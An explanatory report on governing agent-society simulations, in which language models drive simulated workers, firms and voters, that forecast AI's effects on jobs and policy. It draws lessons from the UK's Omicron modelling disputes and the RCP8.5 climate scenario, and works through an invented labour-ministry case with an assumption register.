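# Governing agent-society simulations that forecast the effects of AI: lessons from pandemic and climate modelling

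## What an agent society is and how it is used to forecast

An agent society is a computer simulation in which many agents interact over time in a shared environment, and a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, generates each agent's actions. The agents stand for people, households, firms or institutions. Smallville, an early example from 2023, was a virtual town with 25 inhabitants. By late 2026, research groups were reporting populations of up to a billion, and companies were selling simulated reactions to clients who wanted to test a product or policy before launching it.

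Some of these simulations now forecast how AI itself will affect wages and public opinion, and what regulation would change. For example, a labour ministry might be considering a rule that would make employers give notice before they hand clerical work to AI systems. If no country has tried such a rule, the ministry has no past data on its effects, so it could order a simulation of clerical employment with and without the rule. Governments have relied on pandemic and climate models in similar situations, and the disputes over those models are the nearest precedent for what can go wrong.

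### From written rules to language models

Agent-based modelling is the older method, and it needs no AI. A modeller writes a program that gives each individual in a population attributes and decision rules, runs it step by step, and observes what the population does as a whole. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025), a study of the market for language models, is a conventional example. Its 2,000 simulated users choose between AI products by a fixed formula that weighs technology level, price, safety and the influence of other users. Firms and a government follow their own rules. The study simulates each of five policy packages 100 times, with 20 steps per run. Anyone can read and dispute the rules in such a model, but someone has to write them for every situation an agent may meet.

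An agent society replaces the written rule with a prompt. The program describes a person and a situation in words, sends the text to a language model, and treats the answer as that person's choice. The language model is called the base model, and the text that describes an agent (age, job, views, history) is the persona. This method helps the ministry because a base model will return an answer about a rule that has never existed. Lee (2026), in *Position*, counts this among the method's attractions, since ordinary estimates are tied to the institutions that produced the historical data, while a modeller can place simulated agents in a hypothetical future.

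The drawback is that nobody can read the behavioural rule any more. Lee warns that the answers can reflect the quirks and biases of the base model instead of the population in question, and will probably depend on how the modeller words the prompts. Li and Tao (2026) argue in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that an agent can produce a convincing transcript and still embody the wrong decision process.

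### One run from start to finish

*Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small simulation that starts with 1,000 workers drawn from Chinese official statistics. Each worker has an age band, an occupation type (routine, manual, cognitive or managerial), a low, medium or high exposure to AI, a wage and a capacity to learn. Wages vary around the official average for each occupation, which ranges from about RMB 78,000 a year for manual workers to RMB 203,000 for managers. The simulated population came within five percentage points of the official shares and within 5% of the official wages.

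The program then turns these numbers into a persona. The prompt tells the base model that it is a worker living in China, then gives its age, job, salary and exposure. For workers with medium exposure, the prompt adds that some colleagues' positions have gone, followed by the sentence "You're worried but not yet panicking." A reviewer might reasonably ask how much of the later behaviour comes from that sentence.

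In this study, each agent's memory is a list of its past actions, and its environment consists of the unemployment rate and the current round. The workers share a labour market but do not talk to one another, so the study is a borderline case of an agent society. In *From Heard to Lived Opinions* (2026), by contrast, simulated households exchange written opinions about the economy as well as choosing how much to work and spend, while a firm and a government follow fixed rules.

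Each round in the Chinese simulation represents one year. An employed agent must answer with a single word: Resist, Migrate, Upgrade or Exit. An unemployed one answers Seek or Remain. Ordinary code then calculates the consequences. A successful upgrade raises the wage by 21%, a failed one cuts it by 5%, and staying in a highly exposed job cuts it by 25%. Over five rounds, average pay in the top tenth of earners rose from 5.27 to 7.66 times that of the bottom tenth, and the number of workers in routine jobs fell from 276 to 100.

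Each execution of a simulation is a run, and the number that fixes its random draws is the seed. A different seed may cause different workers to lose their jobs, so modellers repeat the run many times. Over 30 repeats, the final pay ratio averaged 7.31, with a standard deviation of 0.41. Large populations smooth out this variation almost entirely. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) reports five runs of an opinion simulation with different seeds, in which the spread between runs always stayed below 0.01% of the average. This agreement shows only that the random draws had little effect, since all five runs could share the same mistake.

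### Basic terms

Arguments about simulations quickly become confused when people use the same word for different things. All the examples in this table come from the ministry's case.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner | The body that orders a simulation and intends to use its result | The labour ministry is the commissioner. |
| Forecast | A statement of what will probably happen, with probabilities that someone can later score | "There is a 70% chance that clerical employment will fall by a tenth within three years." |
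| Scenario | A statement of what would happen if stated conditions held, with no claim that they will | "If AI prices halve and the rule passes, clerical employment falls by 8%." |
| Parameter uncertainty | Doubt about the values of a simulation's inputs | Nobody knows what share of dismissed clerks find work within a year. |
| Structural uncertainty | Doubt about whether the simulation contains the right processes at all | The simulated firms cannot move their offices abroad, though real ones might. |
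| Scenario uncertainty | Doubt about the outside conditions and policies under which the simulation runs | Nobody knows how capable AI systems will be when the rule takes effect. |
| Verification | Checking that the code does what its authors say it does | A tester confirms that a dismissed clerk stops drawing a salary in the program. |
| Validation | Checking that the output matches the real world closely enough for the purpose | The ministry compares a simulated past decade with its own employment records. |
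| Robustness audit | Changing design choices that should not matter and recording whether the conclusion survives | The team rewords every persona and looks at whether the rule still saves jobs. |
| Ensemble | Several simulations of the same question, reported or averaged together | Three teams simulate the rule, and the ministry publishes all three results. |

The wage study contains all three kinds of uncertainty, and they behave differently. One kind concerns the parameters. When Hu and colleagues raised the chance that a job seeker finds work from 0.57 to 0.75, the final pay ratio rose from 7.66 to 8.39. Another parameter is more doubtful. Workers in highly exposed occupations have a 54% chance of moving or leaving, based on an estimate that 54% of Chinese jobs could be at risk from AI over the coming decades, but the simulated workers choose every year. If the rule applies in every round,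 it would by itself leave about four of the original 180 highly exposed workers after five years, and the simulation ended with one.

Structural uncertainty is harder to see because it concerns what is missing. The Chinese simulation has no firms or vacancies, and its wages follow preset rules, so a rule that binds employers would have nothing to act on. More generally, Li and Tao note that when a policy works through incentives or institutions that the simulation lacks, the modeller can leave it out or write it into the prompt as an instruction, and either choice can produce a false effect. The order in which agents act or exchange information is also part of the structure. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) reports an experiment in which changing such rules altered the collective outcome while the agents' preferences and payoffs stayed fixed. The base model is also part of the structure,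 since it stands in for the whole theory of behaviour. In the wage study, the final pay ratio ranged from 7.66 to 9.82 across four base models with the same population and parameters.

Scenario uncertainty comes from outside the program. Hu and colleagues simulated their market with and without AI shocks, and improving the code will not show which scenario will occur in China.

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ferrara, 2026) supports the case for such audits by showing that small changes to the format of a persona or the framing of a game moved the rate of cooperation by up to 76 percentage points. The change that caused the 76-point shift in one leading base model moved the rate in another by a single point.

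### Who builds agent societies

Universities and public research institutes run most of the open platforms. AgentTorch is an open-source framework from the MIT Media Lab, and its developers used it to simulate 8.4 million New Yorkers and reproduce patterns of work and movement in the city. Chopra (2025), in *New Paper at AAMAS 2025*, also describes a partnership with New Zealand's Environmental Science and Research institute that simulates 5 million citizens. According to Chopra, by February 2025 the system was helping the authorities prepare for H5N1 bird flu and the supply-chain disruption it might cause.

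The research platforms advertise their size, but their headline numbers measure different things. Light Society, built by Guan and colleagues, connects a billion agents in one network to study trust and the spread of opinion. Those agents share 10,000 profiles from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, and a small model trained on the base model's answers replaces most calls to the base model. MatrAIx holds 8.3 billion persona records, roughly one for every living person, but Li, Hao and colleagues (2026) report 18,189 actual trials. The platform tests websites, apps and chatbots on simulated users, who do not interact with one another.

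In the Hong Kong household simulation *S²-MAS*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) constructed 500 million personas from survey data and took 12 million households from them. Each household decided whether to postpone a large purchase or finance some or all of it, once under ordinary conditions and once with a bigger purchase goal and a higher credit limit. A separate ledger then carried income, spending and debt forward for twelve months. The simulation took just under four hours on 14 graphics processors. It is a serious attempt to keep the accounts accurate, but households choose only once under each set of conditions and do not affect one another.

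*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a trade-off between computing power, running time, the number of agents and the accuracy of each one, so a builder who wants a million agents has to give something up. OASIS, a platform for simulating up to a million social media users, does not call the base model for every action or keep all its agents active at once. These compromises are not deceptive, but a commissioner who hears "a billion agents" should ask how many distinct personas there were, how often the base model ran, and whether the agents interacted.

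Two start-ups dominate the commercial side. Simile grew out of the Smallville work. In *The Simulation Company*, it announces "the first AI simulation of society", with agents modelled on real individuals, and says customers use it to rehearse earnings calls and test policy changes. Its investor Bain Capital Ventures, in *The Human Layer of AI*, reports a funding round of more than $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion. Aaru assembles thousands of agents into statistically representative populations and surveys them in place of people. Roytburg (2026), in *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients*, names EY, Accenture, McDonald's and Bayer among its clients and investors. Aaru also simulated the voters in New York's mayoral primary. It concedes that it failed to predict what individual figures such as Donald Trump and Jerome Powell would do, which matters for questions that depend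 on a few decision-makers.

### Simulations of AI's own effects

Few of these systems are about AI, and Lee still calls the use of language-model agents to study AI's effect on work an emerging direction. Lee expects it to complement existing economic methods rather than replace them.

On jobs, the Chinese wage study is the most detailed attempt. It concludes that repeated AI shocks widen the gap between high and low earners, but its control runs complicate this. With AI shocks switched off, the pay ratio still ended at 6.40, well above the main run's starting value of 5.27. When agents picked their actions at random, the shocks made no clear difference, with the ratio ending at 5.68 with them and 5.77 without. The effect of AI in this simulation thus depends on what the base model has the workers do, which nobody can inspect.

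Hu and colleagues also tested a training subsidy of RMB 3,000 for workers earning less than RMB 80,000. Attempts to upgrade skills rose from 3,289 to 3,836 and successful upgrades from 1,673 to 1,807. From the third year, the pay ratio was lower than without the subsidy, but the Gini coefficient, a broader measure of inequality, showed no clear fall. Between 93% and 97% of eligible agents took part each year, a rate that any ministry would want to compare with take-up of its own training schemes. Hu and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as evidence about mechanisms, not as "validated forecasts".

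Simulations have covered opinion about AI mainly as a test case. Guan and colleagues gave their billion agents the statement "AI automation will lead to mass unemployment" and let the best-connected fifth of the network influence the rest. The population moved towards agreement when the influencers were split between agreement and neutrality, but only to neutral when they were split between disagreement and neutrality. The other agents had started with random opinions, so the lean towards agreement must have come from the base model and how it interpreted the personas. The simulation provides no evidence on whether real populations lean the same way.

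There is less work on regulation, and it is more varied. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) combines several language-model agents with time-stamped policy data to study how AI policy affects stakeholders and how coalitions behave. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) uses generative AI to compare many policy options at an early stage. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) uses agents that play strategic games to study trust in regulation.

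For democratic institutions, the closest example is *PoliticalSim* (2026), by Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, which simulates voters and members of parliament and lets a researcher switch political factors on and off one at a time. It models politics in general rather than AI's effects on politics. In a related project, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Prabhu, 2026), agents deliberated about AI policy on behalf of 746 real participants, who can object to how they were represented. The project does not make predictions, though it is easy to confuse with a forecast.

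### Why policy use needs more governance

People argued for using simulations to guide policy long before language models existed. Recht (2026), in *Limits to Simulated Growth*, discusses a 1971 paper by Jay Forrester, an electrical engineer turned social scientist. Forrester argued that policymakers always decide with models, most of them in their heads, and that a computer model at least makes its assumptions explicit. An agent society has only part of that advantage. Its wage rules and ledger can be inspected, but its assumptions about how people behave are embedded in the base model and can't be inspected in the same way.

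This is tolerable in research because other groups can rerun a simulation, change the base model and publish a correction, and a mistake causes the researchers some embarrassment. A ministry has to act before anyone knows the outcome. In Lee's example of clerical work, it may not be possible to check a forecast properly for several years, and the statistics may still change after that. By then the rule will have been in force for years, and the clerks will have lost or kept their jobs. This is why Ferrara wants simulations audited for robustness before they inform any decision, and why *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* argues that simulations should support decision-makers and never replace them.

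Waiting does not solve the whole problem either, because nobody can observe what would have happened under the option the ministry turns down. Suppose it adopts the notice rule and clerical employment falls by 5%. The only estimate of how many jobs would have been lost without the rule comes from the simulation, and no statistical office can collect the data to check it. Similarly, once a government has closed schools and shops during a pandemic, nobody can check a model's projection of how many people would have died if they had stayed open. Climate modellers face the same problem with every emissions path that the world does not follow.

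## Deciding whether the job is a forecast, a scenario or an exploration

The commissioner has to decide whether it wants a forecast, a scenario or an exploration before anyone writes a persona. The same code can produce all three, and a chart of clerical employment falling over two years looks the same in each case. The commissioner should therefore write its choice into the contract, before there are any results to argue about.

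Anyone who issues a forecast accepts that others will score it. The modellers have to name the quantity, the date and the statistic that will be used to check the forecast. They also have to attach probabilities, because without them nobody can judge how surprising the real figure is.

A scenario must state its conditions, including those that seem too obvious to write down. It does not fail merely because events turn out differently, but nobody may cite it as a reason to expect any outcome.

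An exploration should be used only to suggest ideas. For example, a ministry might use one to discover that employers could dodge a rule by handing staffing decisions to a contractor abroad. That is worth knowing, but the ministry would still have to find out from real employers whether they would do it, and it could not use figures from the exploration in an impact assessment.

### The Omicron scenarios

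In mid-December 2021 the Omicron variant of Covid-19 was doubling about every two days in Britain. Ministers had to decide quickly whether to go beyond "Plan B", the fairly light restrictions then in force in England. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) advised them, relying on a subgroup, SPI-M-O, for its modelling. The numbers that caused the trouble come from an SPI-M-O (2021) consensus statement dated 15 December and published three days later. It compared three levels of restriction and described the stricter two using steps from that year's plan for leaving lockdown.

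| Measures assumed in England | Peak hospital admissions per day | Peak deaths per day |
|---|---|---|
| Plan B continues | 3,000 to 10,000 | 600 to 6,000 |
| Equivalent to Step 2 of the lockdown exit plan | 3,000 to 7,000 | 500 to 3,000 |
| Equivalent to Step 1, the strictest (peaks while the measures last) | 1,500 to 5,000 | 200 to 2,000 |

SPI-M-O wrote beside these figures, "These are not forecasts or predictions," and added that the ranges were an imprecise summary of work by several groups. But the same statement also contained forecasts. SPI-M-O said infections were "almost certain" (95% to 100%, as its annex defined the term) to peak far above the level of January 2021 unless the government went beyond Plan B. It also said England was "highly likely" (80% to 90%) to have 1,000 to 2,000 hospital admissions a day by the end of the year. A reader who had just seen those phrases could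 easily apply them to the table, which gave no probabilities.

The caveats got shorter as other people passed the figures on. *SAGE 99 Minute*, the record of SAGE's own meeting, reports that modelling indicated a peak of at least 3,000 admissions a day without further measures, with "many uncertainties" about the worse cases. An exhibit held by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) presents the same ranges as what sticking to Plan B "would mean". The exhibit lists the uncertain assumptions, but people use "would mean" for consequences they expect.

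The government kept Plan B. *The need for methodological pluralism in epidemiological modelling*, by Streicher, Broadbent and Hellewell, reports that daily deaths in England peaked at a seven-day average of 202. Simmons, in The Spectator, gives a peak of 273 on 21 January. Both figures are less than half the bottom of the range.

Streicher and colleagues accept that a scenario differs from a forecast, but argue that the difference disappears once the condition comes true. SPI-M-O described what would happen under Plan B, and ministers stayed with Plan B, so the description became a forecast that anyone can check. On this reading, the forecast failed in two ways, because its range of 600 to 6,000 was too wide to plan with and the actual figure still fell outside it. UnHerd (2024), reporting on the paper, simply called the figures forecasts.

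The critics blame SAGE's reliance on mechanistic models, which simulate how a disease spreads, and its neglect of simpler methods that extend patterns in existing data. At the time, they had used deaths in Gauteng, a South African province that Omicron had reached earlier, to estimate a worst case equivalent to 295 deaths a day in England. They also point out that 6,000 deaths against 10,000 admissions implies that 60% of hospital patients would die, which any official could have found by dividing one column of the table by another. The share in England had been 43% in the first wave and had fallen to 16% with Delta, the variant before Omicron.

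The modellers reply that their figures depended on much more than Plan B. In a second statement, dated 19 December, the chairs of SPI-M-O wrote that the possible outcomes "cannot be given prior probabilities" and advised against relying on the precise numbers. Neither of the two models behind the figures predicted whether people would become more cautious of their own accord. Graham Medley, who chaired the modelling group, wrote in The Spectator that models cannot predict numbers accurately, mostly because behaviour is so unpredictable. In an article with colleagues, Medley described the worst case as "only one of the many possible futures" under consideration.

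Nobody yet knew how severe Omicron was, either. In *My Twitter conversation with the chairman of the Sage Covid modelling committee*, Fraser Nelson, The Spectator's editor, reported JP Morgan's observation that the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine had assumed Omicron to be as deadly as Delta. That was true, but the other modelling group, at the University of Warwick, tried severities down to 10% of Delta's, and SPI-M-O's table used Warwick's runs at 20% and 50%. Even at 20%, Warwick's model gave a peak of 3,000 to 9,000 hospital admissions a day, so assuming a milder virus would not by itself have made the winter look quiet.

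The dispute is over which conditions the scenario included. If Plan B was the only condition, it was met and the range was wrong. If the scenario also assumed a certain severity and unchanged behaviour, it never happened, and the miss is weaker evidence against the model. The second reading is closer to what the modellers wrote at the time, but a scenario with enough assumptions can never be wrong. The range was also supposed to reflect uncertainty about severity and vaccines, and actual deaths still fell below it. A fairer test is to rerun the model with the severity and behaviour that researchers later measured. If it then produces about 200 deaths a day, the inputs were at fault, whereas if it still produces 600, the problem is in the model's structure.

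The choice of scenarios also mattered. City A.M.'s *Modellers exclude South Africa data indicating Omicron is milder than Delta variant* reports that Medley told Nelson "decision-makers are only interested in scenarios where decisions have to be made". Nelson's *What Patrick Vallance doesn’t say about Sage* quotes another remark from the same weekend, "we generally model what we are asked to model." Several journalists took this as an admission that the modellers were trying to frighten ministers into a lockdown. Freedman's *New approach needed to avoid Covid data disputes and modelling misunderstanding* called that an unfortunate misunderstanding that Medley's tweets had done much to encourage.

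It makes sense to concentrate on scenarios that call for action, because a hospital needs no special plan for a quiet winter. But scenarios chosen this way don't show which outcome is likely, and the middle of their range is not a best guess. A commissioner that wants a mild scenario has to ask for one.

### What the Covid-19 Inquiry found

In November 2025, the Inquiry's chair, Hallett (2025), concluded in *Core decision-making and political governance* that ministers "failed to grasp the distinction" between forecasts and scenarios.

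Her main example comes from autumn 2020, a year before Omicron. Modellers had drafted reasonable worst-case scenarios, meaning the worst that could realistically happen if the government took no countermeasures. The government used them to argue publicly for a second lockdown. When events turned out differently, newspapers and some politicians attacked the modellers for failed predictions. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the Inquiry that nobody had presented the scenarios as predictions but people had often interpreted them that way.

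Medley remembers the Omicron episode differently. Nelson's *How Britain (narrowly) avoided lockdown last Christmas* quotes him a year later as saying that his group "made sure that the people we were talking to did understand". Hallett's detailed example predates Omicron, so it does not show that Medley was wrong. Perhaps the people in the briefings understood the figures and those who heard about them second-hand did not.

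Some of the trouble came from how the government commissioned the work. Patrick Vallance, then the chief scientific adviser, told the Inquiry that officials often asked questions too detailed for the available evidence, and requests for very specific scenarios overwhelmed SPI-M-O. Advisers did not always know what the government was trying to achieve. John Edmunds, one of the modellers, said the group was slow to model a full lockdown in early March 2020 because it was unclear whether ministers would find one politically acceptable. If a commissioner doesn't tell modellers which options it is considering, they may not model the important ones.

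The official account of the modelling, *Chapter 5* of an independent report for future chief medical officers and scientific advisers, confirms that early requests tended to ask for predictions. Requests improved after a central team in government began to coordinate them, and the chapter gives the planning for the end of lockdown in spring 2021 as the best example. Modellers could not know how well vaccines would work or how people would behave once restrictions eased, but they could show that both mattered a great deal. They advised ministers to use the data to time each step instead of fixing dates in advance. This was a good use of a scenario because it produced a rule for deciding when to ease restrictions.

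The chapter also says "Modelling is not forecasting", which goes too far. It describes projections that extended current trends by a few weeks, assuming no change in policy or behaviour, and Hallett counts forecasting among the ordinary uses of epidemiological models. Each figure needs a label saying whether it is a forecast, a scenario or an exploration. Hallett wants governments to prepare a short training module on modelling for decision-makers. However, critics quoted in GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* accuse the Inquiry itself of confusing modelling with forecasting in its figure of 23,000 avoidable deaths.

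### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

In climate research the same confusion took about a decade to develop. Around 2010, climate modellers agreed on four standard pathways for future greenhouse gases, so that research groups could use the same inputs in their models. They named each pathway after the extra energy that the gases would trap by 2100, in watts per square metre. RCP8.5, the highest, assumed a large world population, slow technical progress, heavy coal use and no climate policy. Its designers placed it near the top of the published scenarios without climate policy and attached no probabilities to any of the four pathways.

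RCP8.5, a climate scenario with unusually high emissions, was useful to scientists partly because strong warming stands out clearly from natural variation. But many studies and news reports later described it as "business as usual", which made it sound like a forecast of what would happen unless governments acted.

In a January 2020 comment in *Nature*, "Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading", Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters urged researchers to stop presenting the emissions pathway RCP8.5 as the most likely outcome. They argued that it would generally require coal use to grow about fivefold by the end of the century. It also led to nearly 5°C of warming, while existing policies already pointed to roughly 3°C. They had no objection to studying RCP8.5 as a worst case.

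Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 later that year. They calculated that total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of those in the pathway, and that it remained the best match up to mid-century. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended on the treatment of land-use emissions, and that fossil fuel emissions were already falling below the pathway.

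Other defenders point out that planners need to consider bad cases, and that warming could itself release more carbon from soils and forests than the pathways allow for. These are good reasons to keep a severe scenario, but they do not justify the label. Even the close match up to 2020 was weak evidence about 2100, because the pathways had barely begun to diverge.

Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues designed the newest set of scenarios for the next round of coordinated climate model runs, and its highest emissions pathway is lower than before. They judge the emissions in RCP8.5's direct successor to have become implausible, given cheaper renewable energy, the spread of climate policy and recent emission trends. The worst case therefore went out of date in about fifteen years, partly because governments had acted on climate change. Assumptions about the price and ability of AI systems will go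 out of date much faster, so a ministry should put a review date on any scenario that contains them. It should also name its no-rule case after the conditions it assumes, rather than calling it "business as usual".

### How much an agent society can claim

Critics of pandemic and climate models could at least read the equations. Researchers still disagree about whether the output of agent-society simulations should count as a forecast or a scenario at all.

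One answer is to grade the claim by the evidence behind it, and Ferrara distinguishes three levels. An exploratory probe uses a simulation to generate hypotheses or illustrate something that might happen, and researchers need to show only that the result does not depend on a single prompt, seed or base model. A mechanism claim explains why an outcome emerges, for example that a simulated population polarises because agents seek out others like themselves. To support one, researchers have to vary the agents' descriptions, memory and interactions, their shared environment, and the way the study measures the result. A policy claim evaluates an intervention and needs the strictest audit, because readers may take a simulated effect for a reliable prediction.

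The standard is higher still for open-ended simulations and for subjects such as public health or financial markets, where a wrong conclusion could do serious damage. The ministry's simulation would be used to make a policy claim about people's jobs, so the highest standard should apply.

An advantage of this scheme is that researchers can apply it to a single sentence in a report. The same run might support "employers may respond by hiring fewer clerks" but not "the rule will save 2% of clerical jobs". However, robustness alone is not enough, because a simulation could give the same answer under every rewording and still be wrong about real employers. Ferrara therefore treats realism as necessary too.

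A stricter position would confine agent societies to the lowest level, where they only produce hypotheses for someone to test on real people. There are good reasons for this, because base models are opaque and their answers change easily with the wording of a prompt. The ministry could then use its agents to look for loopholes in the rule, but it would have to interview employers or try the rule in one region to test what they found.

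That is a sensible default for a young method, but a regional trial takes time and can miss effects that appear only when every firm is under the same rule, such as dismissed clerks competing for fewer vacancies across the country. The restriction is also hard to enforce, because a minister who has seen a number will remember it, however it was labelled.

Chen (2026), in *Human-Simulation Interaction*, attributes the trouble partly to how people use these systems. Users of older agent-based models moved sliders, ran batches and compared the results. In an agent society, the user describes a situation and reads a reply, as with a chatbot, so a policymaker ends up judging one answer after another instead of finding out which conditions change the outcome. Chen draws on Steve Bankes's 1993 distinction between consolidative modelling, which gathers established knowledge into one model that stands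 in for the real system, and exploratory modelling, which accepts that many models are plausible and examines how the conclusions vary among them. Chen recommends that policymakers use agent societies for exploratory modelling and judge them by whether they reveal considerations that nobody had thought of.

The argument is persuasive about the interface but less reassuring about the results. Chen concedes that exploring can produce false confidence as easily as insight, and adds that language models tend to produce probable text, which limits variety. A ministry could run a thousand variations and still see only the responses that its base model makes likely.

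Some evidence suggests that practitioners can work in this way. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) describes an evacuation simulator with 12,278 agents representing the crowd at a large outdoor graduation ceremony. A language model chooses each agent's destination and its reason for going there, and ordinary code moves the agents through the space. Five emergency-preparedness professionals used the system on three disaster scenarios, changing announcements, exits and staff positions while it ran. They compared branches of the simulation instead of scoring finished plans, questioned agents that behaved unexpectedly, and found weaknesses in their planning that they had not noticed before. The study covers one setting and few users. It shows that the tool helped experts think, but not that real crowds would behave like the agents.

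Researchers on a similar project worked with a university emergency-preparedness team for a year and eventually built a simulation of 13,000 agents at a campus gathering. Its results informed volunteer training, evacuation procedures and infrastructure planning, although it made no predictions. The researchers advise starting with scenarios that users can verify, because people who have seen a simulation handle a familiar situation have some reason to trust it in an unfamiliar one. They also recommend using rough early versions to draw out knowledge that practitioners have never written down.

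The ministry could follow this advice by first simulating an office change that its own staff lived through, such as the move to online tax forms. This would justify only limited trust in the simulation, because a change from ten years ago involved different technology and incentives. The ministry can also combine exploration with grading by starting with an exploration and allowing stronger statements as the evidence for them comes in. But once a figure is going to influence whether the rule passes, the ministry is making a policy claim, even if the report calls it something else.

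### Writing the ministry's question

The labour ministry, its rule and its figures are invented. Suppose the ministry has dropped the idea of a notice period and now proposes to require human review of every staffing decision an AI system makes, such as whom to dismiss or which vacancies to leave unfilled. Its contractor will build an agent society of 10,000 workers and 500 firms. The outcome is the percentage change in clerical employment after 24 months.

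Many officials would begin by asking what the rule will do to clerical jobs. This question combines a forecast of what will happen to those jobs with an estimate of the rule's effect, which is a comparison with a world that nobody will observe.

Written as a forecast, the question might read:

> If the rule takes effect on 1 January 2028, what are the probabilities that national clerical employment will fall by more than 8%, fall by 3% to 8%, and do neither between the last quarter of 2027 and the last quarter of 2029? The percentage change is the one first published by the national statistics office. If the rule does not take effect on that date, the question is void.

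Suppose that the contractor answers 20%, 50% and 30%, and that employment then falls by 2%, the outcome it gave 30%. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened, counting the correct outcome as 1 and the others as 0. Lower scores are better. The contractor scores 0.2² + 0.5² + 0.7², or 0.78, which is worse than the 0.67 it would have scored by giving each outcome a third. One bad score could be bad luck, so the ministry should ask for separate forecasts for several regions or quarters.

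To estimate how many jobs the rule would save or cost, the ministry needs a scenario:

> Suppose the price of AI systems able to do routine clerical work halves over 24 months, demand for firms' products stays level, every firm complies with the rule, and no other labour law changes. At the end of that period, by how many percentage points does the change in clerical employment differ between the 500 simulated firms with the rule and the same firms without it?

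The answer might be that clerical employment falls by 4% with the rule and 6% without it. The ministry should state the conditions every time it repeats this result, and should not attach a probability to it. It also helps to convert the result into a number of agents. If a tenth of the 10,000 simulated workers are clerks, the two-point difference is 20 agents.

The condition most likely to cause problems is full compliance, because a manager who approves whatever the AI system suggests has technically reviewed it. The ministry should therefore order another scenario in which managers at half the firms approve suggestions without properly considering them. Given Medley's remark about which scenarios decision-makers want, it should also ask for one in which AI spreads so slowly that the rule hardly matters.

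After two years, the ministry can score the forecast as soon as the statistics appear. Scoring the scenario takes longer, because someone has to find out how far AI prices fell and how many firms complied, rerun the simulation with those values, and compare the result with actual employment. Even this checks only the branch with the rule. The ministry and its contractor should agree on the procedure before either sees a result. Otherwise they will end up arguing about which conditions were part of the scenario, as the critics and defenders of SAGE did.

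If the contractor can neither defend any probabilities nor list the conditions, the ministry can still order an exploration. It would ask how firms might obey the rule and cut clerical jobs anyway, then take the answers to real employers before drafting the law.

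## Recording the assumptions

In its scenario question, the ministry fixed the price of AI systems that can do routine clerical work, but not how much of a clerk's job those systems could do. The program cannot run without that figure, so someone on the contractor's team will have to pick one. If that person records it only in a settings file, the ministry may never learn that anyone made a choice.

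An assumption register is a list of such choices that the team keeps from the first day of the project. The Government Analysis Function's *AQuA Book* (2025), the UK government's quality guide for analysts, recommends that each entry describe the assumption, estimate its effect and reliability, and give the date, the reason, who made it and who signed it off. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) has drafted a template that adds the place in the code where the assumption applies, a range around the value and a date for the next review.

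### What belongs in the register

Neither document deals with agent societies in particular, so the ministry would have to tell its contractor what to include.

| Subject | What to record | Ministry example |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Exact version, provider, settings, dates of use, and the date when its training data ends | A dated version, in use from March to May 2027, with training data up to autumn 2026 |
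| Personas | The data source, how the team combined the attributes, and the full wording | 10,000 workers based on a national labour force survey |
| Prompts | The full text of every instruction | "You are a payroll clerk" |
| Memory | How much of the past each agent sees, in what order, and what the program drops | The last six months, most recent first |
| Network | Who hears from whom, and whether the links change | Clerks talk to colleagues in the same firm |
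| Starting knowledge | What each agent knows on the first day | 60% of firms have heard of the rule |
| Timing and stopping rule | What one round represents, who acts first, and when the run ends | One round a month for 24 months |
| AI capability | What AI systems can do in each simulated year, and at what price | See the sample entry below |
| Omissions | Each missing process, and which way its absence probably pushes the result | Firms cannot move their offices abroad |

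Some of these assumptions are easy to mistake for technical details. A team that draws age, job and experience separately can match every national average and still create a 19-year-old with twenty years in payroll. Assumptions about what agents know at the start are even easier to miss. Li and Tao point out that modellers often introduce a new policy by describing it in the agents' prompts, which confuses the policy's existence with people's awareness of it. If the contractor pastes the rule into the prompts of all 500 firms, it has assumed that every employer in the country knows about the rule on the day it takes effect.

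The length of a round matters for a similar reason. *Too Human to Model* (2025) describes a mismatch between conversations, which take minutes, and simulation rounds, which often stand for months or years. If a round stands for a month and two simulated clerks talk about AI once a round, a few lines of dialogue have to represent everything they heard about it that month.

Omissions are the hardest assumptions to record because no line of code contains them. The team can at least write down the likely direction of the error. If real firms can escape the rule by moving work abroad and simulated firms cannot, the simulation probably overstates how many jobs the rule saves. *On qualitative uncertainty in modelling assumptions* (Groen and Harbach, 2026) deals with this kind of doubt, which the usual numerical methods do not capture.

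Here is how the ministry's entry for AI capability might look, with invented figures:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and location | A-14, firm settings file, line 62 |
| Assumption | AI systems can do 40% of a clerk's work without correction in 2028, and 55% in 2029 |
| Range | 30% to 50% in 2028, and 35% to 80% in 2029 |
| Source | The lead modeller's judgement after reading two forecasts that disagreed |
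| Who chose it | Lead modeller, 3 March 2027 |
| Who signed it off | The ministry's chief economist, 17 March 2027 |
| Rating | Quality red, impact red |
| If it is wrong | The rule saves 2 percentage points of clerical employment at the chosen values, 0.5 points at the bottom of the range and 3.5 points at the top |
| Next review | September 2027, or earlier if a new AI system makes the range look wrong |

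The colours follow the template *Assumptions and caveats log*, which rates an assumption's quality separately from its impact. A red rating for quality means that little evidence supports the assumption, perhaps only one person's opinion. An official short of time should start with the entries rated red for both quality and impact.

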